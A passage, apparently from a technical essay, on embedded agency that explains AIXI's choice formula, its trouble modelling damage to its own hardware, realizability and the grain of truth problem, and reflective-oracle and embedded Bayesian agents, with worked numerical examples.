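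Austerity sometimes settles which frame to use. If the first agent is certain that both agents will choose alike, she thinks only two worlds are possible. She can't draw the first frame with those two, because it also needs the worlds in which the agents choose differently. She can draw the second frame, which uses only worlds she thinks possible. If she has any doubt that the choices will match, all four worlds are available and she can draw both frames, so she needs some further reason to prefer one.

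Garrabrant later moved on to finite factored sets, which represent each possibility in a set as a combination of answers to several independent questions. For example, a string of five zeros and ones answers five questions, one about each digit. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he says he is trying to build a theory in which he does "not have to make that choice of what counts as an agent". He hopes to derive agency from a difference between the order of events in an agent's reasoning and their order in physics. When a person drives to the shop because she is going to eat later, the meal comes before the drive in her reasoning but after it in physics. Garrabrant calls this a vague hope, and says he feels more confused about how to define an agent in the new theory than he did before.

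Herrmann's condition can at least distinguish the person from the weather. A forecast of rain makes carrying an umbrella more desirable to the person and makes her more confident that she will carry one. The weather has no desires that its behavior could follow. But a theorist who uses this difference to choose the frame has already identified the person in the world, what she wants, and what she may learn.

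## Fixed input-output channels and agents larger than their world

Computer scientists usually define an agent by its inputs and outputs. Herrmann cites a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. This makes it natural to describe an agent as a function from everything she has perceived so far to her next output. The fifth claim against decision theory is that it gives the agent fixed input and output channels and assumes she can hold a full model of the world beyond them. Both are true of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner.

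### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step AIXI sends an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. If the exchange ends at step m, AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment, written as a program that takes in actions and prints observations and rewards. The condition on q keeps only the programs that would print this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end.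 The alternating sums and maximums work back from the last step, averaging over what the environment might return and assuming the best action at every later step. The arg max picks the first action of the best plan. The formula needs no separate rule for learning, because a program that fails to reproduce the past drops out of the sum.

Suppose that one step remains and that only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B, and the longer gives 0 for A and 3 for B, then the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI chooses A.

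In reality, infinitely many programs fit any past, and no computer can carry out the calculation, because it would have to know which programs print a given sequence, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. A computer can approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI's probabilities can be approximated this way but its choices can't. AIXI is therefore not one of the programs q.

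### Damage to the machine

Each program q receives AIXI's actions as input. The program can describe cities, people and the robot whose motors the actions drive, but not the process that selects the actions, because that process is AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI's model of its environment has a slot that the agent fits into.

This makes it hard for AIXI to take account of damage to its own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI believes its policy is fixed, and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Imagine that AIXI controls a robot, which can reach two doors by a shortcut or by a longer route. The shortcut pays 2 and the longer route pays 1. One door then pays 10 and the other pays nothing. The shortcut passes a strong magnet that will scramble AIXI's program and make it choose the bad door. By the formula, the routes are worth

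Shortcut: 2 + max(10, 0) = 12

Longer route: 1 + max(10, 0) = 11

So AIXI takes the shortcut and gets 2. Its hypothesis about the doors may be perfectly accurate, since the good door would yield 10 if the robot opened it. AIXI errs by taking the maximum, which amounts to assuming that it will still choose well when it reaches the doors.

AIXI could reach the right decision through a false hypothesis. In some programs q, the magnet cuts the robot's control cable, so the bad door opens whatever AIXI sends, and the shortcut is worth only 2. AIXI can therefore represent a broken cable or a broken motor, but it can represent a broken processor only by mistaking it for one of these. It also can't learn from the accident, because nothing computes the formula once the magnet has scrambled the program.

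### What carries over to Savage and Jeffrey

Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks have no channels, and both can handle the magnet. Savage's agent chooses a whole plan, and its outcome in each state includes everything that adopting the plan leads to. In a state where the magnet would scramble her, the plan "take the shortcut, then open the good door" has an outcome worth 2. Jeffrey's agent can use her credences about her later choice:

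U(shortcut) = 2 + 10 × P(good door | shortcut)

U(longer route) = 1 + 10 × P(good door | longer route)

If she is certain that the magnet would scramble her and that she will otherwise choose well, the values are 2 and 11. Even Levi, who ruled out predicting one's present choice, allowed predicting later ones. The complaint about fixed channels therefore applies to AIXI but not to either philosophical framework. A theorist who applies either framework to a machine with one camera and one motor may add channels to describe that machine, but the framework itself does not require them.

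The other part of the claim, about holding a full model, does apply to both theories. Savage's states include everything relevant, and in the grand world they include everything. Jeffrey's algebra may contain no complete worlds, but Bolker's theorem still requires a probability for every proposition at every level of detail. If the agent is part of the world and her own workings affect what happens, these descriptions must cover her too, including the reasoning she is doing now. She can use a small world that omits most of this, but then she has to trust that she has omitted nothing important, and Savage found no usable test for that.

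### Realizability

The demand is greater when the agent has to learn. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts credence among them as evidence comes in. Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the set and has positive probability.

Some guarantees hold even if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. If an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/8, then she gives any run of evidence at least 1/8 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Her total loss, measured in bits, can therefore never exceed the hypothesis's by more than three, however long she goes on predicting. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume that the world is computable. For each computable predictor, there is a fixed limit on how far AIXI's total loss can exceed the predictor's, whatever the world is like.

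Other guarantees fail. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 3/4 and that it is 1/4, which she initially thinks equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds of 3/4 against 1/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are five ahead, the odds are 243 to 1 in favor of 3/4, and when tails are five ahead, they are reversed. Because the coin is fair, both leads will keep recurring, so she will swing forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that probabilities may be badly calibrated and causal conclusions wrong. They also point out that the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability.

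A hypothesis about a world that contains the agent has to describe her as well. One worry is that an exact description of everything in her head would fill her head. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this is not decisive. A short description can determine a large world, so a small agent might know the true laws and initial conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them.

A more serious worry is that a model can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road under construction, knowing that the builders will look at the map and build something else. Every map will be wrong, no matter how large it is.

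Agents who try to predict each other face a version of this problem. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly show each other a penny. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. Ann thinks Bob either always shows heads or always shows tails, so after the first round she copies whatever he showed last. If Bob's hypotheses about Ann don't include copying, his beliefs are unrealizable. If we add copying to his list and he thinks it likely enough, he should switch sides every round, but switching isn't on Ann's list. Adding it to her list changes her best strategy, and so on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general question in 1993 as the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who don't know which members of the class they are facing.

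### Limited agents and embedded agents

Herrmann distinguishes two projects that aim to fit agents into nature. One studies bounded agents, who have limited time, memory and energy. The other studies an agent who has no such limits and regards herself as part of nature like anything else. He takes up the second. His model is Keats's Apollo, a "foreseeing God", where "foreseeing" means having coherent probabilities. He notes that embedded agency, as Demski and Garrabrant use the term, covers both projects.

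We can sort the complaints by whether more computing power would remove them. It would help with the complaints that Emmy can't store a model of her world and that a Bayesian must know every logical consequence of her beliefs. Herrmann thinks the second comes partly from setting up the model badly. If an agent doesn't know whether 9,797 is prime, we can include some worlds where it is and some where it isn't, and let her discard the worlds where it's prime when she finds that it equals 97 × 101. Demski and Garrabrant warn that credences that allow for such impossibilities may swing wildly as she conditions on one proof after another. Either way, agents face this difficulty because they can't finish their calculations, and even a mathematician who stood outside the world would face it.

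The magnet poses a different problem. A simplified version of AIXI, with a list of a hundred short programs, would run on a laptop and would still value the shortcut at 12. More computing power wouldn't correct this error, because the error comes from where the formula puts the agent.

Realizability involves both kinds of problem. An agent may fail to include the true hypothesis because her memory is small, but Ann and Bob have trouble with their lists however clever they are. AIXI's power is part of its problem, because no computable hypothesis can contain an agent that does what no computer can. For an ideal agent to fit inside her own hypotheses, those hypotheses therefore have to be as powerful as she is.

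### Hypotheses as powerful as the agent

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy, because it takes a stronger oracle to answer the same question about programs that use the first one. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which avoid the hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may use the same oracle.

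M can ask the oracle about its own output without contradiction, even if it then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Suppose that M asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *t* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *t*. If 1 − *t* were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so 1 − *t* would be 0. If 1 − *t* were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so 1 − *t* would be 1. The only consistent value is *t* = 1/2, which the definition permits because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*, here 1/2.

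Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor then built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines that can consult a reflective oracle. Reflective AIXI is also such a machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds with other agents like it. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to the grain of truth problem. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a computer can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answers. However, nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

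Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they offer a complete solution. Their class contains every computable strategy and an optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. If Bayesian players know the game and repeat it forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. If the players know only that the game is computable, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling, in which a player sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to her credences, and acts for a while as if it were true.

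The players in these results have unlimited time to think, and each believes that the others choose their strategies independently. A player's environment consists of the game and the other players, so it includes the player's equals but not the player itself. Wyeth and Hutter still consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. Their main reservation is that it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

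### Agents who are part of their own hypotheses

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to let its hypotheses predict its actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. It weights hypotheses partly by how well they predicted the actions, so a hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose weight if it predicted the actions badly. When the environment's reward is just the number the agent outputs, an adversary who chooses the actions can drive the probability joint AIXI gives to a run of correct rewards towards zero. This can't happen to ordinary, dualistic AIXI. If its hypothesis with this rule has a prior weight of 1/1,000, it gives the whole run a probability of at least 1/1,000, whatever actions it takes.

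The cause is a failure of realizability. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the source of its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed an adversary. They note that there is no reason to assume one for reflective AIXI, because its hypotheses can describe its own behavior.

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their agent has credences over universes, each of which describes her own behavior along with everything else. They prove that her predictions, including those about herself, converge on the truth with probability 1 if she gives the actual universe positive credence, a condition called a grain of truth. Her formula for choosing also requires a grain of uncertainty, which is positive probability for every finite history, so that the formula never divides by zero.

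The proof applies a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The grain of truth is hard to secure because the actual universe contains the agent. Changing the agent's prior may change its actions, and therefore the universe that the prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles solve this problem. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own overall predictions instead of about single machines. All agents who use it must share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but when a program never finishes, they may assign its missing probability arbitrarily to either output.

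Because an agent of this kind favors short programs, she starts out giving extra weight to universes in which other agents resemble her, and she treats her own actions as evidence about theirs. Suppose two agents each run a 1,000-bit program. Describing two unrelated programs takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one program and adding that both agents run it takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this sort always makes an agent's policy carry some information about her environment.

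They concede that a dualistic agent could behave the same way if she were certain of a single peculiar environment whose responses matched the embedded agent's conditional predictions. But they think the two agents would still differ, because the embedded agent is uncertain which universe she is in. This difference can affect behavior if an agent uses her uncertainty to decide when to explore, as in Thompson sampling.

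Converging on the truth does not guarantee good choices. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day and cares only about that day's payment. She has a credence of 0.9 that she is in a universe where she always takes the $5, and she divides the rest between two universes where she chooses at random. In one, with credence 0.09, taking the $10 gets her nothing. In the other, with credence 0.01, it gets her $10. Taking the $5 gets her $5 in all three universes. (A negligible credence in a universe where everything is random supplies the grain of uncertainty.) Given that she takes the $10, the odds are 9 to 1 that she gets nothing, so she values that choice at $1. She therefore takes the $5 every day, as she does in the universe she thinks most likely. After ten days, her credence that she will take the $10 next time is about 1 in 18,000, and she still values that choice at $1.

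Both conditions hold in this example, and her predictions about what happens are excellent, but the theorem doesn't cover what would follow from an act she never performs. A more patient agent might try the $10 once to find out, unless her prior against it were stronger. Accordingly, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each acts optimally given her own beliefs. The proof needs a further condition for agents who always plan the same number of steps ahead, but not for agents who plan further and further ahead. Priors of Solomonoff's kind don't meet that condition.

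This theory also keeps the channels, because every universe strictly alternates actions and percepts. Although the agent now has a model of herself, she doesn't always use it. Suppose her self-model correctly predicts that the magnet would make her open the bad door. When Meulemans and colleagues' ideal planner evaluates the shortcut, she replaces the self-model with the highest-scoring policy, so she still values the shortcut at 12. They also define a one-step planner, who considers alternatives only for her next action and relies on her self-model after that. She values the shortcut at 2 and the longer route at 11, so she stays away from the magnet. A two-step planner also considers alternatives for the door, so she values the shortcut at 12 and takes it.
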